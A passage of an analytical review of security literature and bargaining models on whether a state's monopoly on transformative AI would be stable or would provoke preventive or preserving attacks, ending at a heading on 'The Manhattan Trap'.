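# Would a monopoly on transformative AI be stable, or would it invite attack?

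## The question and its terms

A state would have a monopoly on transformative AI if only that state or its companies had artificial intelligence able to change economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers in international security disagree about whether such a monopoly would be stable or would lead someone to use force.

In the scenario at issue, one state is a few months from finishing an AI system that could give it lasting superiority over all others. Its rival knows or believes this, and can either attack now, while the two are still close to equal, or wait and accept the outcome. If the leading state finishes first, it will be the only one with such a system for a while, and can either let the rival catch up or use force to make sure it never does. Both states have to choose without knowing how powerful the system will be, how far along the other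 side is, or whether an attack would work. In most of the literature, the two states are the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

### What one state would have to hold alone

"Transformative AI" describes an effect and leaves open how the system works and whether it resembles a human mind. Most writers on war and AI prefer "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which describes an ability, though they do not all define it the same way. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of essays commissioned by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors let each author define AGI and then noted that most of the definitions described a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a human, across a general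 range of work and with some autonomy.

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote one of the essays, uses a stricter definition. His AGI must also be able to improve itself and create new applications, because enthusiasts base their predictions of explosive growth and sudden military change on these abilities. Whether a system has them matters a great deal to the question of war. If it could only do office work as well as people do, it would make its owner richer, but a rival could catch up at an ordinary pace. A system that improved itself might widen the gap every month, so that a rival that waited would fall further behind.

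Superintelligence is AI more capable than AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes it as perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI systems that do AI research would produce better systems, which would do the research faster, and so on, in a process called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and his co-authors think AGI alone could have consequences comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, though they also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

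That reply is one reason to distinguish AGI from transformative AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence without giving up too much, and might sometimes fail. Mueller assumes the process would take more than a few years. So a state could be the only one with AGI and not yet be much stronger than before.

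The extreme case is called a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to impose one's will on all rivals and keep that position. A monopoly might or might not bring such an advantage.

A monopoly is also different from a lead. A state has a lead when its rivals have weaker versions of the same technology, and a monopoly when they have nothing that can do the same job. The line was easy to draw for nuclear weapons, since a country either had a working bomb or did not. AI may offer no such line. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that development is continuous and has many dimensions, with no single threshold that confers omnipotence. CNAS also allows that AGI's arrival might be neither discrete nor observable. If they are right, a government could go to war over a monopoly that was really a lead of a few months, or could fail to notice a real monopoly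 until it was too late to act. Mueller thinks the facts matter less here than what leaders believe about them. That must be true of the decision to attack, since leaders would be acting on a forecast.

### Three meanings of "stable"

People can easily argue past one another about whether a monopoly would be stable, because "stable" can refer to three conditions. Durability means that the monopoly lasts and no rival builds or steals an equivalent. Deterrence means that some state would like to use force against the monopoly but does not dare. Contentment means that no state, whether leader or follower, has a reason to use force.

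In the RAND volume, "stability" generally refers to conflict between states, according to its editors. By that definition, a monopoly that vanished peacefully within a year would count as stable, though someone concerned with who ends up running the world would be unlikely to call it that.

Some of the conditions can also hold without the others in other ways. If a leader bombed its rival's data centres every two years, shortly before they became good enough to matter, its monopoly would be durable but there would be no peace. If a leader's new AI frightened every other government, but fear of nuclear retaliation kept them all from attacking, there would be peace without contentment, and it would last only as long as those governments believed the threat. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, was not durable, but it ended without a war between the United States and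 the Soviet Union.

Mueller's account of how the AI race might lead to war fits this division well. He says the race, or the AI that came out of it, would first have to give leaders a motive to use force, such as insecurity or hubris. Deterrence would then have to fail, meaning that those leaders decided force was a good idea despite the risks. Either contentment or deterrence would therefore be enough to keep the peace. Mueller puts most of his trust in deterrence. He observes that hostility between states has always been common but wars between them are still rare, so a race that made governments feel insecure would not necessarily make them fight. This is a fair point about large wars, but he is less sure that deterrence would stop small attacks or attacks that the victim cannot trace.

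Durability and contentment also conflict. A follower has most reason to fight a monopoly that looks permanent, since it can wait out a short one. The leader, by contrast, is most tempted to use force when it expects its monopoly to end, because a monopoly that will last by itself needs no defending. If the monopoly is worth a great deal, one side or the other has a reason to attack, however long it is expected to last. Both can be content only if it is worth rather little. Much of the disagreement about war is therefore about how much a monopoly would be worth, and for how long.

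### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

In a preventive attack, the attacker expects the balance of power to get worse for it and would rather fight now than later. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike and wants to strike first. Israel's attack in 1967, when it believed that its neighbours were about to invade, is the usual example of pre-emption.

By this standard, nearly every attack that people discuss in connection with AI would be preventive, because a model in training does no immediate harm to other countries. The danger is what its owner might do with it in a year or in five. The exception would be an attack by a state that had good evidence, beyond the existence of the AI itself, that its rival planned to use a new system for a disarming strike as soon as it was ready.

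Still, people often speak loosely of "pre-emptive" strikes on AI programmes, a habit older than the AI debate. EBSCO's *Preemptive Strikes Overview* recounts that after the attacks of September 2001 the United States tried to equate pre-emptive strikes with preventive war. The Bush doctrine of 2002 claimed a right to attack "preemptively" against long-term threats as well as immediate ones, which was very controversial at home and abroad. The word is attractive because a pre-emptive attack may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not.

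Among RAND's studies, *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006) treats the law most fully. In general, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the authorisation of the United Nations Security Council. China and the United States can each veto the Council's decisions, so neither could obtain permission to attack the other. That leaves "anticipatory self-defence". The traditional standard requires the attacker to know with certainty or near-certainty that an enemy attack is imminent, so a preventive attack fails it by definition.

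Legal scholars have proposed looser standards, though as of 2006 none had won wide acceptance. One would permit a state to attack when it is about to lose its last chance to forestall a threat, even if the threat is still some way off. The standard example is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. A follower whose rival was about to finish a superintelligence would make this argument. A leader could make it too, but would have to explain why the stronger party needed to attack in self-defence. Another proposal would give states more latitude against graver threats, which would suit anyone who believes that AI puts national survival at stake. Most of the scholars rejected this proposal, holding that the size of a possible harm does not affect the legality of striking first.

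The law alone may not restrain a frightened government. *Striking First* treats legality mainly as a influence on how much political damage an attacker suffers, because it affects whether others see the attack as legitimate.

Pre-emption and prevention also require different intelligence. A government considering pre-emption needs to know whether an enemy is about to strike. It can look for troops and missiles on the move, although the enemy's intentions may stay hidden. A government considering prevention has to predict what a rival will be able to do, and will want to do, years from now. Spying can't fully settle that, because the rival may not have decided yet.

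### Preserving and denying attacks

Preventive attacks over AI could come from either side. In a preserving attack, the leader uses force to stop others from ending the monopoly it already has. In a denying attack, a follower uses force to stop the leader from gaining a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared the two for RAND in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be used to keep a monopoly than to prevent one.

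"Leader" and "follower" are roles that either country could fill. In a CNAS study, Jacob Stokes urges the United States to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If China were ahead, an American strike on a Chinese data centre would be a denying attack, driven by fear of living under China's monopoly. If the United States already had AGI and China did not, the same strike would be a preserving attack, driven by fear of losing its own monopoly.

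Whether a country attacked would also depend on how clearly it could see its rival's progress. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they suspect many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way in the other.

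Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack loosely, counting cyberattacks along with armed force, so an attack need not mean a war. The possible targets in his essay include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and the AI models themselves, as well as people, from researchers to investors. An attacker might use missiles, hacking, sabotage, assassination, threats or propaganda. These attacks differ in how outrageous they are and how easily the victim can tell who was responsible, and both affect what happens next. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a state might corrupt a training run and never be found out. Mueller suspects, however, that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

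The probability of an "attack" can be very different from the probability of a "war." Burdette and Demelash wrote in the abstract of their first version that preventive *war* is more likely as a means of preserving a monopoly. In the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they changed "war" to "*attacks*" in the same sentence, which makes the claim broader.

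Stokes discussed nearly the whole range at an online event on 4 September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). His options ran from diplomacy, intelligence work and cyber operations to military strikes on the data centres that would train and run a Chinese AGI, and he acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war between the two countries. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, replied the next day that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases in the region and targets in the United States. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government. He said that he did not want a war and that only the prospect of severe consequences would prevent one, so he was appealing to deterrence rather than contentment.

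### Where the question came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question much of its present form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It became a policy debate in March 2025, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy". They proposed that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Michael Mazarr's later *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead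 of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) asks how the United States could avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than how to win or slow it.

As of December 2026, no state has a monopoly on transformative AI. American companies have a lead of only months over Chinese ones.

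## Bargaining theory: how an expected shift in power can cause war

War destroys things that both sides want. Two governments in a dispute could avoid this loss by estimating how a war would end and dividing what is at stake accordingly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments sometimes fail to do this. Much of the later theory of preventive attack, including work on AI, builds on his answer.

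### Why rational states might not settle

In Fearon's simplest example, two people have to divide $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Whatever the odds, some split is better for both than fighting, though the side more likely to lose has to accept a smaller share. Even if a state expected to gain more from war than it lost, one still has to explain why it could not get the same gain by negotiating, without the losses of fighting.

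Fearon thinks two explanations hold up, one of which is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff or keep quiet. If both people in the example were sure of winning, each would demand at least $80 and no split would satisfy both. Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan could not easily correct the Russians. They had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining convincingly how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

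Much of the information about an AI programme is private. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can show roughly how large a rival's data centres are, but not which algorithms run in them or how capable the resulting systems are. Rivals' capabilities become even harder to judge once developers keep their best models to themselves.

In the other explanation, the commitment problem, a bargain fails because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the terms later. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans once it was stronger, but the promise would have had little value because nobody could have enforced it. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing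 to risk war.

In this account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an invasion. A follower in the AI race could reason the same way even if it were sure that the leader would never attack it, because the leader could still dictate terms on trade, territory or anything else. Delaney argues that superintelligence would make the problem unusually bad. Other countries can normally punish a state that breaks a treaty, but they by definition cannot punish one with a decisive strategic advantage.

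Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed when an expected shift in power leads to war even though both sides know everything about each other. To prevent an attack, the rising state has to offer its declining rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting now. It can hand over everything there is to share this year and promise more for later, but the rival won't believe a promise that would leave the rising state with less than it could then take by force. If this year's benefits and the believable promises don't add up to enough, the rival fights. This happens when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the amount the two sides would save by avoiding war, so the shift has to be fast as well as large.

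Powell also considered prizes that seem impossible to divide, which is how many people think of superintelligence. He noted that two states could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as in a war, and both would be better off because they would avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser could refuse to accept the result, so the obstacle is again that states cannot commit themselves to an agreement.

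### A worked example

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 a year. Each values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 in total. One state is declining. It would win a war this year with probability p, but from next year on only with probability q. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good, and a war reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

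If the declining state fights now, it gets 10p − c on average. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, the rising state sets the terms and offers the declining state just enough to keep it from fighting. That offer is worth 10q − c next year, or nothing if 10q − c is negative, and 0.9 times as much today. So waiting yields at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10q − c). The table uses p = 0.6.

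| Case | q | c | Fighting now | Waiting, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall in power | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Small fall in power | 0.55 | 1 | 5 | 5.05 |
| Large fall, costly war | 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, the declining state attacks even though both sides know the odds and would prefer a deal. In the second, waiting is slightly better for it. The break-even point is a q of about 0.54, so with a cost of war this low, even a modest loss of power is a reason to fight. The cost of war matters just as much. When q is 0.1, any c above 5, half the value of the prize, removes the motive to attack.

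The declining state does badly in this arrangement, which follows Fearon's model, because its rival makes all the demands. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers. If war would also cost the rising state 1, waiting is worth 2.8 to the declining state instead of 1 when q is 0.1. The declining state still attacks, but not if war would cost it more than 3.2. When c is 1, it attacks only if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.34. A follower that kept some bargaining power after losing the race, perhaps because the leader needed its factories or minerals, would have less reason to fight.

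Whether a shift in power causes war can depend on its speed. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 as before, but by 0.05 a year over ten years, with c at 1, it never does better by fighting under either arrangement. It loses little in any one year, and its rival can make up for that loss. The same final imbalance might be peaceful if it took a decade but dangerous if it took a few months, so the risk of war depends heavily on whether AI progress is continuous or ends in an intelligence explosion.

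Either the leader or the follower can be the declining state. Suppose a leader with a monopoly has a 0.9 probability of winning a war and expects this to fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up, while a follower expects its own probability to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Both expect to lose 0.4, but the follower would rule out war if it cost more than 4, and the leader only if it cost more than 8, because the leader's current chance of winning is higher. This fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement, reached with a framework of political variables, that war is more likely as a way to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. The result in this example depends on war costing both sides the same and on the leader's monopoly already being useful on the battlefield.

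The argument depends heavily on several other assumptions. Both governments know p, q and c, and neither likes gambling for its own sake. War settles the dispute permanently, whereas the loser of a real war might be able to rebuild its data centres. Each state acts as a single decision-maker, though Powell also describes a ruling faction that goes to war because victory would help it stay in office, even when the country would do better to settle.

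The cost of war, c, also stays fixed in the model while the odds change, which may be the least realistic assumption for countries with nuclear weapons. A country has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces can survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. While both sides have one, c is probably far too high for war to be worthwhile. If AI let the leader disarm its rival, the leader's cost of war would fall along with the rival's chance of winning, and the shift would be much larger than it would be from the change in q alone. Fearon also measures c relative to the value of what is at stake, so a government that believed its survival depended on the AI race would count the same destruction as a smaller cost.

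The example leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. Powell observes that a state able to deter its rival indefinitely may still prefer to fight if one war looks cheaper than endless deterrence. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state trying to hold an AI monopoly could face similar costs for surveillance, defence and an endless technical race, so it might have a motive to attack even if no sudden shift in power were coming.

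### When the attack is smaller than a war

A state that wanted to stop an AI programme might sabotage it or bomb a few buildings rather than start a full war. Suppose the state loses k by striking, the strike halts the shift in power for good with probability s, and this year's division of the prize is the same either way. In the first case in the table, a state that does nothing gets nothing from next year on. If its strike succeeds, it could still win a war next year with probability 0.6, so its position would be worth 5 next year, or 4.5 today. The state therefore does better to strike if 4.5s is greater than k.

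A strike with an even chance of success would be worth any cost up to 2.25. But k has to include the victim's possible retaliation, and even a small risk of a very large war can offset most of the gain. A 5 per cent chance that the strike would lead to a war costing 50, for example, would by itself add 2.5 to k, and s would then have to exceed 0.56.

A limited strike can tempt a government that would never choose war, provided it has some way other than the threat of war to hold on to what the strike protects. If c is 6 and the rising state makes the offers, a successful strike gains the declining state nothing, because it could not credibly threaten war afterwards and would have to give way anyway. If the declining state makes the offers, and war would cost its rival 1, a successful strike is still worth 4.5 to it.

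### Not knowing how far the rival has got

In the worked example, both sides see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make, rather than from economic growth. If its rivals can observe that choice perfectly, their threat to attack deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If they cannot, the state may be tempted to arm secretly before they can stop it. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

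This seems to contradict Powell's argument that complete knowledge does not prevent war. The difference is that in Debs and Monteiro's model the state can decide not to grow stronger. AI may not resemble their case. A government can refrain from building a bomb and lose little else, but companies develop AI for profit, and a country that gave up the most advanced systems might also lose medical advances and economic growth. The threat would have to be frightening enough to outweigh those losses, and the state making it would have to distinguish a forbidden project from ordinary business.

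Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, come closest to modelling a technological monopoly directly. Two states bargain year after year over a prize, and each year there is some chance that a state without a new military technology will acquire it. Bas and Coe assume that no one could enforce an agreement to do without the technology. In their model, the state with the monopoly attacks only if it would lose a lot of power when its rival caught up, and its rival is likely to catch up soon.

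An example shows the size of the effect under their formula. Suppose a state with a monopoly would win a war with probability 0.8, but only 0.5 if both sides had the technology. With the discount factor still at 0.9, suppose war costs each side 0.1 a year forever, or 1 in total. The leader then attacks only if its rival has more than a one in three chance of catching up in the next year. If war costs each side twice as much, the leader never attacks, even if its monopoly is certain to end soon.

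War can also come before anyone has the technology. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the two sides are equal at 0.5 for now and only one of them could get the technology next year. If the other side expects to live in peace with the new leader on the best terms available, it attacks only when its rival's chance of getting the technology is above two in three. If it expects the new leader to attack it later to protect the monopoly, it attacks when that chance is above about 22 per cent. The fear of a preserving attack can therefore produce a denying attack. In the AI race, a leader that talked openly about using force to keep its monopoly would give followers a reason to act before it had one.

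Bas and Coe's historical cases include the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. European ships brought firearms to some Maori tribes before others. The tribes without firearms had nothing comparable to a secure second strike to deter an attack, and the armed tribes tried to destroy or enslave them. Bas and Coe interpret this as partly preventive, with the armed tribes acting while they still had the advantage.

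When a rival's chance of catching up rises over time, the leader prefers to delay an attack until the rival is close to success, because war would harm the leader too. The rival has a reason to hide its progress, and might succeed sooner than anyone expected. A monopoly can therefore end peacefully even if its holder would have been willing to fight for it. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) extends this reasoning to a state that sees its rival's efforts and progress only imperfectly. Some programmes then surprise the watching state, some set off crises, and the watching state may start a "mistaken" preventive war.

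Such waiting may be harder with AI, which may have no threshold as clear as a working bomb. A leader that planned to attack at the last moment could miss that moment, or attack a programme that was years from success.

### Models built for AI

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games that include attacks. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides would be better off cooperating, which brings the most economic growth, but each does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build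 up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals, or the spread of AGI to others.

The first game leads to sabotage by construction, because it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Its relevance depends on whether the real payoffs have that form, and they might not if sabotage were likely to fail or to provoke serious retaliation. The result for repeated play is more interesting, because repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. Fearon explains that this may not work between deadly enemies, since a player eliminated by the first betrayal cannot punish it.

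Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which examines whether it could be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public supports it. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth less, depending on the size of the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C.

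Four cases are possible, depending on C and on how far ahead one state is. In the first, both states pause. In the second, which the paper calls "Preemption", both race. In the third, the leading state pauses while the one behind races to overtake it. In the fourth, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust.

If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and a head start matters a great deal, then according to the paper's formulas a mutual pause is stable when a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. But a mutual race is also stable until that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between those figures, each state will do whatever it expects its rival to do. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the figures drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Pausing becomes easier when there is less to win, and bargaining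 theory would suggest the same about avoiding war.

The model cannot, however, show whether anyone would attack, because no state in it can strike, sabotage or threaten another. "Preemption" means only that both keep racing. This omission matters most when the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader would then see its rival taking a 15 per cent risk with everybody's future, and would have reason to use force both to keep its lead and to avoid the catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a high C makes a moratorium more attractive, but if states could attack, it could also make them more tempted to enforce one by bombing. The game also ends after the states choose, so it cannot include a leader that waits until its rival is about to succeed, as in Bas and Coe's work.

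### The missing numbers

Theory can predict whether the risk of war rises or falls when power shifts faster or war becomes more damaging. Estimating the probability of war between the United States and China would require values for p, q, c, s and k, which no model supplies. Even with correct values, the theory might not predict whether war breaks out in a particular case. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon's theory, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Statistical studies can test for the predicted pattern across many past rivalries, but there have been no rivalries over superintelligence to study.

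Governments can disagree about p, the odds in a war today, as Russia and Japan did in 1904. They are likely to disagree even more about q, which depends on what a technology that does not yet exist would do for its owner. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had also looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because almost none of the imagined weapons would reliably defeat a nuclear second strike.

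That difference could determine whether there is a war. If the fall in power in the table's first case is only a possibility, and c is 1, the declining state does better by attacking when the chance of the fall is above about 11 per cent. Delaney's figure is well above that threshold and the reader's is just below it. The threshold rises to 44 per cent when c is 4, and when c is above 5, even a certain fall would not justify the war. The cost c depends mainly on whether nuclear forces would survive and whether leaders would use them, and AI might change both.

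The strike's chance of success, s, depends on technical factors: how many data centres an attacker would have to destroy, whether copies of the model exist elsewhere, and how soon the victim could rebuild. The cost k depends mostly on how the victim would respond, which its own leaders may not know until the strike happens.

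## Keeping a monopoly by force compared with stopping one

Bargaining models don't give values for s, the chance that a strike succeeds, or k, what the attacker loses by striking. Ranking a leader's attack against a follower's requires those values, so it has to rely on judgements about politics. Burdette and Demelash, who posted the first version of their RAND study in May 2025, set out to make those judgements.

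### The RAND comparison

Burdette and Demelash assumed, for the sake of argument, that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and studied the political consequences. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. This is a lower bar than Mueller's because it doesn't require the system to be able to improve itself. They listed variables that shape the pressure to use preventive force, applied them to AGI, and analysed three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to an attack. Their analysis is structured judgement rather than measurement, so someone who weighs the variables differently could reach a different ranking.

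In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark quotes the later version of the study on the four variables. They are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well the various forms of attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The last variable covers both the fear of war and the fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

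In the bargaining example, the expected shift is the fall from p to q, effectiveness is s, and cost is k. The inevitability of conflict is harder to see there, because the example assumes that a stronger state takes everything it can get. A government that trusted its rival not to do that would have little reason to mind falling behind. Britain, for example, is not going to bomb American data centres, however far ahead the United States gets.

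According to the passages that Clark quotes, attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more so if they expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. Leaders might then gamble on war, but only if they also believed that their enemies were committed to destroying them, that force could prevent this, and that using force would not set off an equally ruinous general war. The need to hold all these beliefs at once may help explain why Burdette and Demelash think war improbable. If four such beliefs each had an even chance of taking hold, independently of the others, a government would hold all four about one time in sixteen. They are probably not independent, though, since a government terrified of its rival's AI may convince itself that an attack would work.

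Clark summarises the finding as saying that a country is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and believes the technology is immensely powerful. But the sentence he is summarising mentions only the beliefs, not being in the lead. It would fit a follower just as well, and perhaps better, since a follower fears a lasting first-mover advantage. The ranking of the two attacks therefore needs separate support.

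### How the leader's position differs from the follower's

The variables and the ranking are Burdette and Demelash's. The comparison in the rest of this part reconstructs how one might get from the variables to the ranking, using invented numbers to show how the steps combine.

A leader with a monopoly has a working system, so it knows that the technology is real and has some idea of what it can do. It also knows roughly what the system took to build, which helps it judge which of its rival's projects matter. A follower considering an attack to prevent the monopoly knows much less. It would have to risk a war over a system that nobody has finished and that might prove less capable than feared.

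Good spying would only partly solve this, because a government can know exactly what its rival is building and still doubt that it will work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says China is likely to track American projects closely because American security is probably too weak to prevent it. But it adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models will scale to superintelligence.

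It is less clear that ignorance makes a follower cautious. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially powerful, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and nearness they can't judge. Sarah Kreps, in her essay for Kreps and colleagues, sees the main danger in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period. If she is right, attacks to stop a monopoly are more of a worry than the RAND ranking suggests.

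The two attackers would also face different targets. A follower would have to cripple the larger and richer of the two AI industries. Burdette and Demelash recommend that countries invest in dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, at least if AGI needs enormous computing power, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. The leader can better afford this. The follower probably has fewer large data centres, and it has no finished system yet to copy and hide elsewhere.

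Timing is another difference. The follower has to strike before the leader finishes, but it can't tell when that will be, and the last stretch may go quickly. The leader can watch its rival's progress and wait to strike until the rival looks close to succeeding, as in Bas and Coe's model. If its first strike fails, it may have time for another.

Finally, the leader may already have weapons that its AI helped to design or operate, whereas the follower has to fight with what it has now. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines an extreme case in which the leader makes a century of military progress in less than a decade and can hack well enough to cripple much of an enemy's forces. Such a leader would have a higher s, and a lower k because its victim could do less in return. Perry World House's *International Security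 and Artificial General Intelligence* notes, however, that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use all it had, and that AGI would have no reliable way into systems physically disconnected from outside networks.

The earlier bargaining example, with a leader and a follower, shows the combined effect of these differences. The leader's chance of winning a war would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 if its rival caught up, and the follower's would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 if the leader finished first. If the cost of war, c, is 1 and the rising state makes the offers, a strike that permanently stopped the shift would be worth 3.6 to either state. Let r be the chance that the feared shift would happen if nobody attacked. A strike is then worthwhile if r × s × 3.6 is greater than k.

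| | Leader (preserving attack) | Follower (denying attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of halting the shift | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| r, chance that the shift is real | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| s, chance that the strike works | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Highest k at which the strike pays | 1.94 | 0.54 |

The leader would accept more than three times the expected loss that the follower would, although both have the same amount at stake. Neither would attack if the strike carried a 5 per cent chance of a war in which the attacker lost 50, because that risk alone would bring k to 2.5. If AI-enabled defences halved the leader's expected loss, to 1.25, the leader would attack and the follower still would not. The same small model can therefore produce both parts of Burdette and Demelash's finding, that attacks are unlikely and that the leader is more likely to attack than the follower. But that result depends on the values chosen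 for r and s, and a sceptic could choose others.

### Why a follower might be readier to fight

The table assumes that both sides have the same amount to lose, which may be wrong. A leader whose monopoly ends goes back to being one great power among several, while a follower that loses the race might lose its independence. Suppose a defeated follower could expect to end up at −L instead of zero, whatever it did afterwards. If it were as sure of the danger as the leader is, with r at 0.9, it would accept a higher cost than the leader once L was above 4. If r stayed at 0.5, L would have to be above 10.4, which is more than the whole prize is worth. People who think national survival is at stake might well put L that high.

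The size of L depends on what the follower thinks the leader would do with its power. Delaney argues that a follower would much prefer a share of the wealth from its rival's superintelligence to risking a nuclear war, but because of the commitment problem, it can't trust the rival to share the wealth or to leave the follower alone. This is Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable again, and it seems likely to matter more to the follower, which would be at the leader's mercy, than to the leader, which at worst would face an equal.

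The follower also needs less from its attack, because it only has to delay the leader until it has caught up. The leader has to keep its rival from catching up for as long as it wants the monopoly. If the leader had to strike every two years indefinitely, at the same discount rate as before, the strikes would cost it about 5.3 times as much as a single one, enough to wipe out its advantage over the follower in the table. It might also have to keep striking several countries.

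However, the most likely follower, China, may not want to fight. In his essay in the RAND volume, Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because it expects to be better at using it. An attack would then be counterproductive, because it would disrupt the research China hoped to copy, and spying would be more useful. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company. Either view would make China less afraid of losing the race, and so lower its L.

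The ranking matters less for attacks where the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. Mueller points out that defences deter by making failure likely, which works only if the attacker would lose a lot by trying. With r at 0.5, a follower that thought an act of sabotage had a one in twenty chance of success would still find it worthwhile at any k below 0.09. A leader could make the same calculation. Both sides may therefore end up sabotaging each other, whichever of them is more likely to start a war.

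### The forecast in *The Manhattan Trap*

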